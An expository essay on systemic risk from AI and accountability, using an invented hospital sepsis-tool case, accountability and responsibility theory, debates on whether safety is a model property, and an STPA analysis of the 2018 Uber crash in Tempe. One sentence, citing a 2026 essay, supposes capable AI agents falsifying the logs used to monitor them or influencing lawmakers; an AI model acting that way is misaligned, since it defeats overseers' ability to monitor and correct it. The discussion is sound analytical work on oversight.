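# Systemic Risk from AI and Accountability in Sociotechnical Systems

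## What a sociotechnical system is and what it means to be accountable

Broadly, systemic risk is the risk that a whole system, not just one part of it, breaks down or does harm. For artificial intelligence (AI), the system includes the model, the organisation that adopts it, the people who work with it and the rules they work under. Many engineers who study accidents think safety is a property of the whole system, and that people can be harmed even when every part is working. Courts, regulators and disciplinary boards, however, require particular people and firms to answer for specific things they did. If the engineers are right, it is unclear what those people and firms should answer for.

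### An invented hospital

Sepsis is a runaway reaction to infection that can kill if treatment comes late. Suppose a hospital installs a vendor's tool that reads patients' records and flags those who may have sepsis, and nurses act on the flags. The hospital treats 1,000 sepsis patients a year, and its nurses missed 100 of them a year before they had the tool. The tool also misses 100, which is within its specification. Because nurses used to miss one sepsis patient in ten, the vendor forecasts that they will miss only 10 of the 100 that the tool misses. They miss 80, which is 70 more than anyone forecast, even though the vendor met its specification and the hospital and nurses followed their protocols.

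The hospital still misses fewer patients than before (80 instead of 100, assuming that nurses act on every flag). But this drop could have come about in two ways. The tool and the nurses may find the same patients hard to recognise, in which case nurses would have missed those 80 anyway and the tool has rescued 20 others. Or perhaps nurses used to miss only 10 patients of the kind the tool misses, and now take the absence of a flag as reassurance. In that case the tool catches 90 patients whom nurses would have missed, but 70 others are missed whom a nurse would once have caught. *Wer ist schuld, wenn Algorithmen irren?* (Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, 2022) describes this kind of complacency, in which people who monitor an automated system step in too late or not at all. If nurses have relaxed, 70 people a year have grounds for complaint that they would not have had before, and nobody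 could tell this from the yearly total alone.

The tool, the staff and the hospital make up a sociotechnical system, which consists of a technical artefact, the people and organisations that build and use it, and the rules they follow. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) lists the components as technical AI artefacts, human agents and institutions, with the artefact automating, supporting or augmenting decisions. The sepsis tool only supports decisions, so it affects patients through what nurses do. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel, whose account is summarised in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, adds artificial agents and the technical norms that regulate their interactions with the other components. The score at which the tool raises a flag is plausibly such a norm. Somebody had to choose that score, and it affects how many patients a nurse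 hears about in a shift.

In this system, the vendor is the developer, who builds the model (European Union law uses the word "provider"). The hospital is the deployer, which puts the model to use, and the nurses are the users, who act on its output. Patients have none of these roles, but the danger falls on them. Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025), in *Ethical risk for AI*, ask whether each person decides about a risk, benefits from it or bears it, and argue that the people who decide are ethically responsible for the risks they impose on those who have no say. Nurses don't fit neatly into this scheme because they make decisions about patients but, as Adensamer and colleagues observe of staff in general, mostly have little or no say in whether to use such a tool.

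Safety engineers use the word "loss" for the harm they want to avoid. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual of hazard analysis, defines a loss as involving something that stakeholders value, such as life or property. In the hospital, the loss is death or lasting injury from late treatment. A hazard comes before a loss. Thomas (2013) teaches that it is a state of the system that leads to a loss under the worst environmental conditions. A patient who has sepsis, with no flag and no nurse suspecting it, is in such a state, but whether she dies also depends on how fast the infection spreads. The 80 misses are therefore 80 hazards, of which only some become losses. This distinction is useful when drawing the boundary of the system, which Dobbe recommends should include conditions over which designers have some control. The hospital can arrange a second look at patients without a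 flag, although it cannot control how fast an untreated infection spreads.

*Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. In the sepsis case, the probability that a patient's sepsis would go unnoticed was 10% before the tool. The vendor forecast that the tool would reduce it to 1%, but the actual figure was 8%. The severity is how much harm late treatment causes the patient. This definition does not establish who created the risk. Douglas and colleagues also object to accounts of ethical risk that consider only harm, since a reckless driver who hits nobody has still done wrong. By the same argument, a vendor that issued a careless forecast would have wronged the patients even if all of them recovered.

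### Accountability as a relation

In political talk, "accountability" can mean almost any virtue of an institution. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) gives the word a meaning that can be checked against practice, because Bovens wanted to find out whether European Union bodies were accountable to anyone. It defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or a single superior. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

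Suppose a health inspectorate learns of the 80 missed patients. The hospital, as the actor, has to give an account by handing over its figures and explaining why it bought the tool and why it trained staff as it did. The inspectors then ask why it relied on the vendor's forecast and whether anyone compared the forecast with the first months' results. After judging the hospital's conduct, they may order changes or publish a damaging report.

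An arrangement that lacks any one of these elements is weaker than accountability. A hospital that only posts its figures on a website is transparent, but no particular forum is examining it. Managers who consult patients' groups before the purchase are inviting participation, whereas accountability in Bovens's sense concerns what an actor has already done. The protocol that directs the nurses is a form of control, but it doesn't require anyone to justify anything. Bovens also requires that consequences be possible, though they need not follow. He avoids the word "sanction" because many ombudsmen obtain redress for people without any formal power to punish. Bad publicity can be a sufficient consequence, and the consequences may come from someone other than the forum.

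An actor usually faces several forums, each with its own standard, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. A forum's standard limits what it can find out about the 70 misses. Bovens notes that when a physician errs, a disciplinary tribunal tries to establish how far the physician met professional standards. A similar tribunal could examine the sepsis nurses one by one, find that each had followed a sound protocol, and leave the 70 misses unexplained. A court would look for a breach of a legal rule. An association of patients might ask the broadest questions, but Bovens doubts that such groups always amount to full forums, because they often lack the power to judge and sanction.

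Bovens wrote about public authorities, and a private vendor may owe an account to fewer people than a ministry does. Adensamer and colleagues report that Maranke Wieringa nevertheless applied his scheme to algorithmic systems in a 2020 review. She described a network in which several actors must explain and justify what they did at different stages of a system's life, to forums inside and outside the organisation. For the hospital, this would mean separate accounts of how the vendor tested the tool, how managers chose it and how the wards used it. The definition alone does not guarantee that anyone would have to explain how these fitted together, which depends on how the network is arranged.

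### Cause, role, fault and liability

A forum can call an actor to account before anyone knows who was at fault. Accountability is therefore separate from fault, and the word "responsible" has several meanings. *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) builds on the work of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart to distinguish causal, role, moral and legal responsibility.

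Causal responsibility is the most general of these. An actor has it if it is a cause of the outcome, even if it is not the main one. Porter and colleagues use a test from legal theory, in which a cause is a necessary element of some set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. When a sepsis patient goes untreated, the tool's missing flag and the nurse's oversight are both causes, because either a flag or an alert nurse would have been enough to start treatment. The tool can be a cause in this sense, just as a storm can. Porter and colleagues hold that the tool cannot be morally or legally responsible, because it cannot choose to act otherwise and no legal system treats it as a person.

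Role responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a position. The nurses' task, for example, is to act on every flag, and they also have a duty of care towards unflagged patients. Porter and colleagues propose that whoever assigns such a responsibility should state it clearly, fit it to the context, keep it achievable and make sure it does not clash with the person's other duties. A rule that nurses on a full ward must suspect sepsis in every unflagged patient could easily be unachievable and clash with their other duties. Adensamer and colleagues set a stricter limit, that the responsibility an employer assigns can never exceed the employee's practical power to decide.

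Moral responsibility comes in two steps. First, an outcome is attributable to a person who helped cause it, could in practice have chosen otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen it. It is then fair to ask for that person's reasons. The second step, blame, also requires that the person fell short of a moral duty or of the care that others could expect. The manager who signed the contract for the sepsis tool chose freely, but she deserves blame only if she could have foreseen that nurses would miss so many patients and was careless in failing to find out. Porter and colleagues call this second step "moral accountability", but "blame" is less easily confused with Bovens's relation between actor and forum.

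Liability is a legal duty to compensate, though Porter and colleagues use the term more widely to include criminal punishment. In the common-law tort of negligence, a claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a harm within the scope of that duty. A widower who sues a nurse for negligence must prove a breach, which is difficult if she followed a sound protocol. Under strict product liability, he could succeed against the vendor by proving a defect, without proving carelessness. Liability also requires a loss. If a patient is missed but recovers unharmed, a court has nothing to compensate, although an inspector can still ask about the error. How a court might divide damages between vendor, hospital and nurse is a separate question of law.

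Accountability can exist with or without any of these. The hospital is accountable to the inspectorate for all 80 missed patients if inspectors can question it and act on its answers, even if no one did anything wrong.

The senses are loosely connected. Porter and colleagues argue that someone must have caused an outcome to be morally responsible or legally liable for it (except that employers can be liable for what their staff do), but that causing it is not enough for either. People often confuse causing an outcome with being responsible for it. NHS England, which runs the English health service, has advised patient-safety investigators to avoid the word "cause" because people associate it with blame. But without talking about causes, an investigator could not distinguish between the two histories of the 70 misses.

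Inferring fault from an actor's role is an equally tempting mistake. UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI holds that responsibility and liability should always be attributable to actors according to their role in a system's life cycle. In an earlier version of *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) reject the word "always" because harm can occur without any role-holder having done something wrong, for instance when a system behaves unexpectedly. The hospital case, as described, appears to be an example.

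Stopping there would let firms hide behind the complexity of their systems. Porter and colleagues argue that unless responsibility can simply disappear, it must trace back to people and institutions. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. The safety driver had been negligent and pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors did not charge the company, despite well-documented engineering failures. Blaming "the system" would have helped the driver, who alone was held criminally liable. It would also have helped the company, unless somebody then asked who had designed the vehicle without sufficient safeguards. Similarly, everyone at the hospital followed protocol, but that doesn't settle who wrote the protocols or whether they should have known better.

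Porter and colleagues' account is less useful when nobody should have known better, because it treats an institution's moral agency as ultimately reducible to that of its members. If no member of the vendor or the hospital fell short, then on this view neither institution did. Anyone who still thinks the hospital wronged its patients needs a different account of institutional moral agency.

Accountability also depends heavily on how one describes the event. In an example from Porter and colleagues, a clinician may be responsible for acting on a radiography system's diagnosis but not for the threshold at which its developers trained it to raise concern. A nurse can likewise answer for a patient on her own shift, the vendor for its forecast of 10 misses, and the managers for relying on that forecast. But the difference of 70 between the forecast and the actual count can't be divided among them,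 because it arose from how the tool and the nurses worked together. Who, then, should answer to patients and their families for the 70 misses that nobody forecast, and for what exactly?

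## The claim that risk belongs to the whole system

Many safety engineers hold that risk belongs to the whole system. They argue that a loss occurs only when conditions in several parts of the system coincide, and that how often they coincide depends on how the parts interact, so the properties of any one part do not determine the risk. These engineers would refuse to divide the 70 misses among the vendor, the managers and the nurses until someone had studied how the hospital worked as a whole.

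In the hospital, a patient goes unnoticed only when the tool fails to flag them and the nurse suspects nothing. The vendor forecast 10 such misses by multiplying the tool's miss rate by the nurses'. That calculation is correct only if the patients the tool misses are no harder for nurses to recognise than other patients. The number would be 100 if the tool and the nurses missed exactly the same patients, and 0 if they never missed the same one, so someone who knew both rates exactly could conclude only that it lies somewhere in that range.

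*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) calls the vendor's mistake common. Organisations multiply the small probabilities that single components will fail, get a tiny number and stop worrying. Testing each component more thoroughly does not help, because a component can meet its specification and still interact badly with the others.

The parts of a system can also change one another. A hospital that buys a patient-monitoring tool may decide it needs fewer nursing rounds. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) describes how people in different parts of an organisation can each save money in ways that are sensible within their own remit, but together create the conditions for an accident that none of them foresees.

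Almost any loss needs several conditions, since even a bomb harms people only if somebody is nearby. That premise matters to the argument only where the other conditions are often absent. If they are nearly always present, one part largely determines the risk by itself, which is why a model that could help someone make a weapon is the hardest case for the argument.

### Ten misses from the interaction

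Suppose an inquiry finds two conditions behind the 80 misses. The hospital cut its nursing rounds when it installed the tool, and the tool tends to miss hard cases, meaning patients whose symptoms also mislead nurses. The inquiry then estimates how many patients would go unnoticed in a year with both conditions, with only one or the other, and with neither. The tool misses 100 patients in each of these four cases.

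| | Full nursing rounds | Rounds cut |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool misses ordinary cases** | 10 | 50 |
| **Tool tends to miss hard cases** | 30 | 80 |

The vendor's forecast of 10 misses was right for a hospital with full rounds and a tool that misses ordinary cases. Cutting the rounds alone adds 40 misses, and the tool's tendency to miss hard cases alone adds 20. Together they add 70, so 10 of the added misses come from the interaction between them. Perhaps a nurse on full rounds often overlooks a hard case at first but notices it on her next visit, whereas a nurse on reduced rounds doesn't return in time.

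Because of those 10 misses, the question of how many misses the cut in rounds caused has more than one correct answer. If the hospital restored its rounds and kept the tool, misses would fall by 50, from 80 to 30. If the vendor corrected the tool's tendency and the rounds stayed as they are, misses would fall by 30, from 80 to 50. The two reductions add up to 80, but only 70 misses are above the forecast. Attributing 50 misses to the hospital and 30 to the vendor counts the 10 twice, while attributing 40 and 20 leaves them out.

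The size of an interaction also depends on the unit of measurement. Among the 100 patients whom the tool misses, cutting the rounds raises the odds that nurses miss them too ninefold, from 10:90 to 50:50. The tool's tendency raises the odds almost fourfold, from 10:90 to 30:70. Multiplying the original odds by both factors predicts about 79 misses, so a statistician who worked in odds would find almost no interaction. Counting patients makes more sense here because somebody may owe each missed patient an explanation, but anyone who claims that two causes interact should state which unit they are using.

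### Three readings of the claim

"Risk belongs to the whole system" can mean, from the weakest reading to the strongest, that risk depends on context, that the total risk is not the sum of the parts' contributions, or that nobody can explain the risk from the parts at all.

The two premises are enough for the weak reading, and real cases are easy to find. Kroll and colleagues discuss a model that American health providers used to decide which patients should get extra care. It used the cost of past treatment as a stand-in for how ill people were. Less is spent on Black patients than on others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. An accountant could perhaps have used the same predictions to forecast next year's spending without harming anyone.

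The premises are not enough to support the middle reading, which also requires data. If the hospital had missed 70 patients with both conditions present, the risk would still have depended on context, but each condition would have had a clear share of the increase. Whether the separate contributions sum to the total increase can vary between hospitals.

The hospital example does not support the strong reading. Gavan Lintern, who writes about human factors, notes that philosophers of science often call something emergent when it cannot be reduced to the properties beneath it. But the tool, the patients, the nurses and their schedule are enough to explain the 10 extra misses. When Kroll and colleagues call safety an emergent property, they mean something more modest: a description of the whole system is simple, while a description in terms of components would be needlessly complex or difficult.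 That difficulty does not rule out an explanation in terms of components. Lintern draws a comparison with weight, which is a relation between a mass and a gravitational force. Nobody can tell what an object weighs from its mass alone, but mass and gravity together explain its weight completely.

The difference matters for accountability because, if the strong reading were true, a firm could plead that nobody could have foreseen what its product would do in combination with everything else. On the weaker readings, somebody could have checked beforehand. Kroll and colleagues think people knew about the hazards behind disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, but failed to act for political, economic and organisational reasons. They consider it a misconception that these were freak accidents caused by unforeseeable interactions. Their examples are famous disasters,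 and warnings are easier to recognise in hindsight, so the examples don't show that most interactions are foreseeable. But the examples do give an inspector good reason to ask the hospital's managers whether anyone considered what would happen to hard cases when they cut the rounds.

### Three senses of "shared" risk

When managers say that a risk was shared, they may mean that several actors produced it, that several people bore it, or that several actors must answer for it. These meanings are easy to confuse. For example, a vendor may say that it shares a risk with a hospital, meaning that both helped produce it, and then conclude that both should pay.

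None of these senses entails another. On a given night, the vendor, the managers and the nurses jointly produce the danger to a single sepsis patient, but only she bears it. If her family complains only about one nurse, that nurse may be the only one who answers for it. A factory owner who secretly poisons a reservoir creates a risk that a whole town bears, but the owner alone produced it and should answer for it. Two doctors may run a practice under an agreement that makes each answerable for the other's mistakes. If one injures a patient, both must answer for it, even though only one doctor produced the risk and only the patient bore it.

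Holding people jointly accountable for a harm they produced together therefore requires a further reason, such as what each of them controlled or could foresee. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) makes a similar point about ordinary users of AI. It responds to the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the risks of general-purpose AI by 96 experts, which warns that malfunctions can cause harm even when users intend none. Someone who acts on a chatbot's bad medical advice helps produce the harm. But Dobbe argues that developers can foresee a kind of malfunction once they know it occurs, whereas a layperson often has no way to spot it. He would make those who develop or deploy the system responsible for prevention.

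### Whether safety is a property of models

Developers usually test a model before anyone knows who will use it or for what. They try to provoke it into dangerous answers, which is called red teaming, and they train it to refuse certain requests. *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that these efforts have limited effect because the model lacks the information needed to distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one. For example, a phishing email tries to get its reader to open a malicious link or attachment. The text of the email is ordinary, and the model that writes it has no information about what the link or attachment contains. A developer could make a model refuse to write all phishing emails only by making it refuse to write any emails.

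They argue similarly about biological weapons. Most of what a would-be bioterrorist would ask concerns synthetic biology in general, so a model guaranteed never to help would have to refuse all bioengineering questions. They also note that the information is already on the internet and that the hard part is obtaining materials, growing cells and spreading the result. They conclude that the main defences against misuse should be outside the model, such as scanners that catch malicious emails whoever wrote them. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) responds to the same difficulty by proposing that only verified users should receive outputs that could be used for good or harm. The safeguard would then be an identity check in the system around the model.

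Narayanan and Kapoor limit their claim mostly to misuse, and they allow exceptions. One is sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used, so developers should train models to refuse requests for them. They first listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, but withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model cannot verify whether the person shown has consented. They still think refusing to generate any nudity is a worthwhile tradeoff for many developers. This concession matters because it means a restriction on the model can be right even when the model cannot distinguish good uses from bad ones, as long as losing the good uses does little harm.

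Dobbe goes further, because his argument covers accidents as well as misuse. He objects that the International AI Safety Report defines safety mainly by whether a model's outputs are harmful, and that its definition of a system includes models and components such as interfaces and filters but leaves out the people. Under that definition, the nursing rounds would not be part of the system, and anyone looking for a remedy would look only at the tool.

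Dobbe also accuses the report of confusing safety with reliability. Accurate facial recognition is reliable, but someone can use it to persecute a minority. Weather forecasts for aircraft are sometimes wrong, yet flying remains safe because crews receive new measurements and train for sudden changes. A part's reliability is thus neither sufficient nor always necessary for safety. He concludes that no model can be safe in isolation and that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron.

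These examples show that nobody should certify a model as safe without knowing where it will operate, but it may still be possible to call a model dangerous without knowing that. Dobbe himself argues, without having a particular hospital or airline in mind, that general-purpose models bring inherent hazards because they are too complex for anyone to understand fully, and that many safety-critical settings would do better with simpler models.

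The best defence of assessing models builds on this asymmetry. Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, claims only that some safety measures belong at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its use. The example of a model that could guide an amateur through making a pandemic virus supports a stronger claim. If millions of people can use it, nearly all of them may be harmless, but the developer has to worry about the one who is not. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* argues that, for models anyone can download and run, expected deaths would keep rising with capability, as amateurs became more likely to succeed and models began to help design new pathogens. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* adds that nobody can take a dangerous capability back once it is online. The developer can decide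 who gets access and under what safeguards only before release, which is a strong reason to hold it accountable for that decision.

Recent history gives the defence some support. *How to solve AI biosecurity* reports that a review by researchers from several universities and companies found in December 2024 that current models posed no immediate risk of this kind. By April 2025 OpenAI judged that its models were approaching its "high risk" level. In May Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4 had improved people's performance on tasks related to acquiring a bioweapon by a factor of 2.53. Laboratories and DNA suppliers can hardly have changed much in five months, so the models probably account for much of the shift. The comparison is rough, though, because different people made these assessments by different methods. Anthropic's figure also describes people working with a model, and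 doing better on a set of tasks is not the same as carrying out an attack.

Even here, the risk depends on the rest of the system. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* itself says that much better screening of synthetic DNA orders could reduce the risk. Transformer notes that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet attacks with biological weapons are extremely rare. The anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, remain the deadliest such attack in modern American history. Expertise alone evidently does not produce many attackers. This is only partly reassuring, because people who spend years earning a doctorate may differ from those who would want a model to do the difficult parts for them.

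### How far the risk varies

Researchers can measure part of this dispute by holding one component fixed, changing the rest of the system within realistic limits, and seeing how much the risk varies. If the risk hardly varies, it is fair to call the component "safe" or "dangerous", but if it varies a great deal, those labels mean little without a description of the setting.

The hospital misses 30 patients on full rounds and 80 on reduced rounds, even though the sepsis tool and its tendency to miss hard cases stay the same. "The tool's risk" describes neither number well. The risk from images of child abuse barely depends on the surrounding system, because producing the image is already a harm. Phishing risk depends heavily on that system, since the same email can be a harmless reminder or the start of a theft.

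Most safety tests are not designed to measure this variation. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) finds that current benchmarks examine predefined behaviours of isolated models and are an inadequate basis for claims about safety in deployment. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, came closer to the test proposed here. They collected answers from three leading models to questions about health and money, and asked professionals to invent profiles of clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. Another language model then rated the safety of each answer on a seven-point scale, first without any information about the user and then with a client's profile.

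Without a profile, the answers scored about 5, which meant "safe". The same answers scored 5 to 6 for clients of low vulnerability but only 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for highly vulnerable clients, a difference of two or three points due to the user alone. In a further experiment, the researchers added details about the user to the question so that the models could adapt their answers, but the gap did not close completely. The study was exploratory, and the researchers did not check the ratings systematically against human judgement. They trust the direction of the effect more than its size. A model told that a client is poor, ill and isolated may also rate any advice lower out of general caution.

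For the weapon, measuring how much the risk varies is not enough. Suppose a downloadable model would cause 10,000 expected deaths a year in a world without DNA screening and 100 in a world with excellent screening. The risk varies a hundredfold with the setting, so Narayanan and Kapoor would be right that context matters enormously. Yet no regulator would accept 100 deaths a year either, and the model should be called dangerous in both worlds. The test should therefore also cover whether any realistic setting brings the risk down to an acceptable level. Keeping the same model on an isolated computer for a few vetted researchers might do so, but that option is gone once anyone can download the model.

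The tester also has to define what counts as the part. *AI as systems, not just models* compares a model to a car's engine and says that the model's performance depends on how the surounding software selects its outputs and which tools it can use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) adds that prompts and users' ways of working shape a model's behaviour, and that whoever runs the system may not control updates to the model. A hospital, for example, may believe that it has kept its tool the same when the vendor has changed it.

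A harder problem is that the part may change the rest of the system. A 2026 essay that takes its title from Leveson's book, *Engineering a Safer World*, warns that capable AI agents could act on the people and institutions meant to control them, for example by falsifying the logs a company uses to monitor them or by influencing lawmakers. Nobody could then vary the safeguards while treating the model as a fixed, passive component. The sepsis tool is far simpler, but it raises the same problem if its arrival persuaded the managers to cut the rounds. If hospitals commonly do this after buying such a tool, then 80 is a fairer estimate than 30 of the misses that come with it, and inspectors can reasonably ask the vendor why its forecast assumed full rounds.

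## How system-safety engineering explains accidents

System-safety engineers investigating one of the hospital's 80 missed patients would ask what was supposed to keep a patient with sepsis from going unnoticed, who was in charge of that safeguard, and why it didn't work. An inquiry that only listed what happened that night, such as that the tool raised no flag, a nurse saw nothing unusual, and nobody came back for six hours, would not give them the explanation they want.

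### From chains of events to failures of control

Safety engineers used to explain accidents mostly as chains of events. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) traces two such methods back to the military technology of the 1940s and the Apollo programme. In failure mode and effects analysis, engineers go through a machine part by part and work out how each could fail and what would follow. In fault tree analysis, they start from the accident and work backwards to the failures that could combine to produce it. Both methods suit machines whose parts break, but no part broke in the hospital case. Investigators who follow a chain backwards also have to stop somewhere, and Dobbe, drawing on Leveson's work, warns that they tend to stop at a technical fault or an operator's mistake and overlook the conditions that made it likely.

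The sociologist Charles Perrow broke with this approach in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that a system with two properties will eventually have an accident, however careful its operators are. The first is interactive complexity, where parts affect one another in ways that operators neither expect nor understand at the time. The second is tight coupling, where trouble in one part spreads to the rest before anyone can intervene. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, recall his example of the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where two pressure gauges gave conflicting readings and left the operators more confused. Perrow also thought that no organisation could fix both problems at once. As Williams and Yampolskiy summarise it, letting local staff decide loosens the coupling but makes the system more complex, while central control simplifies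 the system but tightens the coupling.

Under Perrow's theory, the hospital's misses would not be inevitable, because a nurse who returns an hour later can often still help. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen's theory fits the hospital better. In 1997 he argued that systems drift towards danger when the pressure to save money dominates. A cut saves money immediately, but the danger it adds may not show for years. If nothing goes wrong, people come to regard the reduced protection as normal, and the next cut starts from there. Kroll and colleagues give the example of the submarine USS *Scorpion*, which was lost after the navy dropped safety-critical work from an overhaul to get it back into service sooner. Rasmussen noted that investigators often conclude that an accident had been "waiting for its release", but he thought the drift was predictable, so managers could watch for it and correct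 it.

Nancy Leveson turned these ideas into an engineering method. Her 2004 accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats an accident as a failure of control. The engineer starts with a constraint, a condition that the system must always meet, such as "a nurse examines every patient at least every four hours". An accident happens when the system fails to enforce such a constraint. Operators and machines can enforce constraints, and so can a physical design that makes the dangerous action impossible, a regulation, or a workplace where people readily report problems. In STAMP, broken parts are one of several ways to lose control.

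### What a controller needs

A controller is any person, organisation or device that acts on a process to keep it within limits. Dobbe lists four conditions for a controller: it needs a goal, which includes the safety constraints it must enforce; the power to act on the process; feedback about the state of the process; and an accurate model of how the process behaves.

The nurses in the hospital had a goal and could start treatment, but the managers had cut the nurses' rounds, which were their main source of feedback. If the nurses also took the absence of a flag as reassurance, their model of the tool was wrong, because the tool missed exactly the patients who were hardest to recognise.

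The four conditions also apply where the loss isn't physical. Dutch authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud, and many fell into debt or lost their homes. The authorities had used a risk-classification system to help decide whom to suspect. In Dobbe's analysis, this system used illegitimate inputs, contained no model of what a false accusation does to a family, and had no constraint to protect the innocent. He thinks officials would have seen the need for a proper way to contest an accusation if they had included the families' finances and health in their model.

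When a controller lacks one of these conditions, it can go wrong in four ways, which engineers call unsafe control actions. For example, a nurse may fail to give an antibiotic that a patient needs, give the wrong one, give it too late, or stop it too soon.

### How STPA works

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is Leveson's method for finding unsafe control actions before they cause harm. Analysts repeat its four steps as the design develops.

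System-safety engineers begin by naming the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, and by deciding where the system ends. Rismani and colleagues illustrate the boundary with a company repairing a roof. The company can put up a fence to stop its workers falling off that roof, but it can't fence the neighbour's.

Next, the analysts draw the safety control structure, a diagram with the controllers with the most authority at the top. Arrows pointing down show how each controller acts on the level below, and arrows pointing up show the feedback it receives. For each downward action, the analysts ask when it would be hazardous for the controller to omit it, get it wrong, mistime it, or keep it up for too long or too short a time. They must state who acts, what they do or fail to do, under what conditions, and which hazard results. For example, they would write "the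 nurse doesn't examine an unflagged patient whose condition is worsening" rather than "human error."

The last step is to trace how each unsafe action could happen. The controller may get poor feedback, have a false model, or correctly follow a bad rule. Each cause leads to a requirement for the design or the organisation.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a four-lane road away from any crosswalk. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own experimental driving system, and one employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The most authoritative account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport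 accidents. The NTSB did not use STPA, but its findings provide most of the information required for an STPA analysis.

The loss was a pedestrian's death. The hazard was that the car came too close to a person to stop. The constraint should have been that the car or its driver always brakes while there is still room. The car was at the bottom of the control structure, and both Uber's software and the safety driver could control it. Uber's managers were above them, and they designed the tests and supervised the drivers. The state of Arizona was at the top and could set conditions for testing on its roads.

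| Controller | Unsafe control action | Type |
|---|---|---|
| **Software** | Did not brake for a pedestrian whom the sensors had detected 5.6 seconds before impact | Missing |
| **Software** | Held back all emergency action for one second | Too long |
| **Safety driver** | Steered 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it | Too late |
| **Uber's managers** | Put one operator in each car instead of two | Wrong |
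| **Uber's managers** | Rarely checked whether operators were watching the road | Missing |
| **Arizona** | Let companies test cars without first reviewing their safety plans | Missing |

The software had good feedback. Its sensors detected Herzberg when the car was roughly 350 feet away and tracked her until the crash. But its model was at fault, as Macrae (2022) explains in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*. The software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and after each change it could no longer use her earlier movements to predict her path. It could also predict a path from an object's likely destination, but Uber had not designed it to do this for unknown objects or for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. At 1.5 seconds before the crash, the software classified her as an unknown object in the car's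 lane and therefore treated her as stationary.

The system registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay to rule out false alarms and reduce the number of violent stops. During that second the car did not brake hard, and no alarm sounded. The alarm came 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 12 feet from Herzberg. Uber had also decided that the system should not brake hard to soften a crash it could no longer avoid, because the company relied on the driver to step in. It had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking too. According to police calculations that Macrae cites, Herzberg needed to walk only another 2.1 feet to get clear, which takes about half a second. Slowing the car even modestly might therefore have saved her.

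All of this software worked as its designers intended. Dobbe quotes Leveson's finding that nearly all serious accidents involving software over twenty years came from flawed requirements, not from coding errors. In Tempe, nobody had required the software to predict the path of a pedestrian in the middle of a block, even though Uber's operators regularly met such pedestrians and Uber trained its operators to watch for them.

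The safety driver had a clear goal and full power to brake, but she lacked feedback, mostly because she was streaming a television show on her phone. Macrae reports that she looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. She looked down again about six seconds before it and looked up only one second before it. Her model of the car probably also played a part. The NTSB calls such long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which may also have affected the sepsis nurses. Uber's cars had driven that circuit about 50,000 times. Long experience of uneventful driving encouraged the driver to rely on the software, even though the designers were counting on her to catch what it missed.

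Uber's managers could have broken this circle. They had cameras pointing at the operators but seldom reviewed the footage. In October 2017 they cut the crew from two to one, while other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two, according to Fortune (2019). They had no formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager, and Macrae adds that operators could not halt the tests if they saw a problem. Some drivers reportedly felt pressure to cover as many miles as possible. This resembles Rasmussen's drift, but it does not prove that Uber cut the crews to save money.

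Arizona had almost no feedback from companies, because it did not ask them for a safety plan before they tested. Macrae reports that Uber chose the state partly for its light regulation, after California had revoked the company's licences for flouting its rules. Federal regulators had issued guidance and invited companies to assess their own safety, but did not require them to submit an assessment.

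Any of several changes would probably have saved Herzberg or at least reduced her injuries. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would likely have had time to avoid the crash or lessen it. Uber told investigators that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. That is the company's claim about its own product, but its other changes require less trust and needed no new invention. Uber put a second operator back in the car, began monitoring operators' attention in real time, and left Volvo's emergency braking on.

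A control analysis identifies other people who had a specific power and failed to use it, but it doesn't excuse the driver. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, Arizona's weak supervision and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly under the influence of drugs. The managers would find it hard to claim that nobody could have foreseen the danger, because in 2017 the NTSB had already criticised Tesla, after a fatal crash in Florida, for a design that let drivers stop paying attention for long periods.

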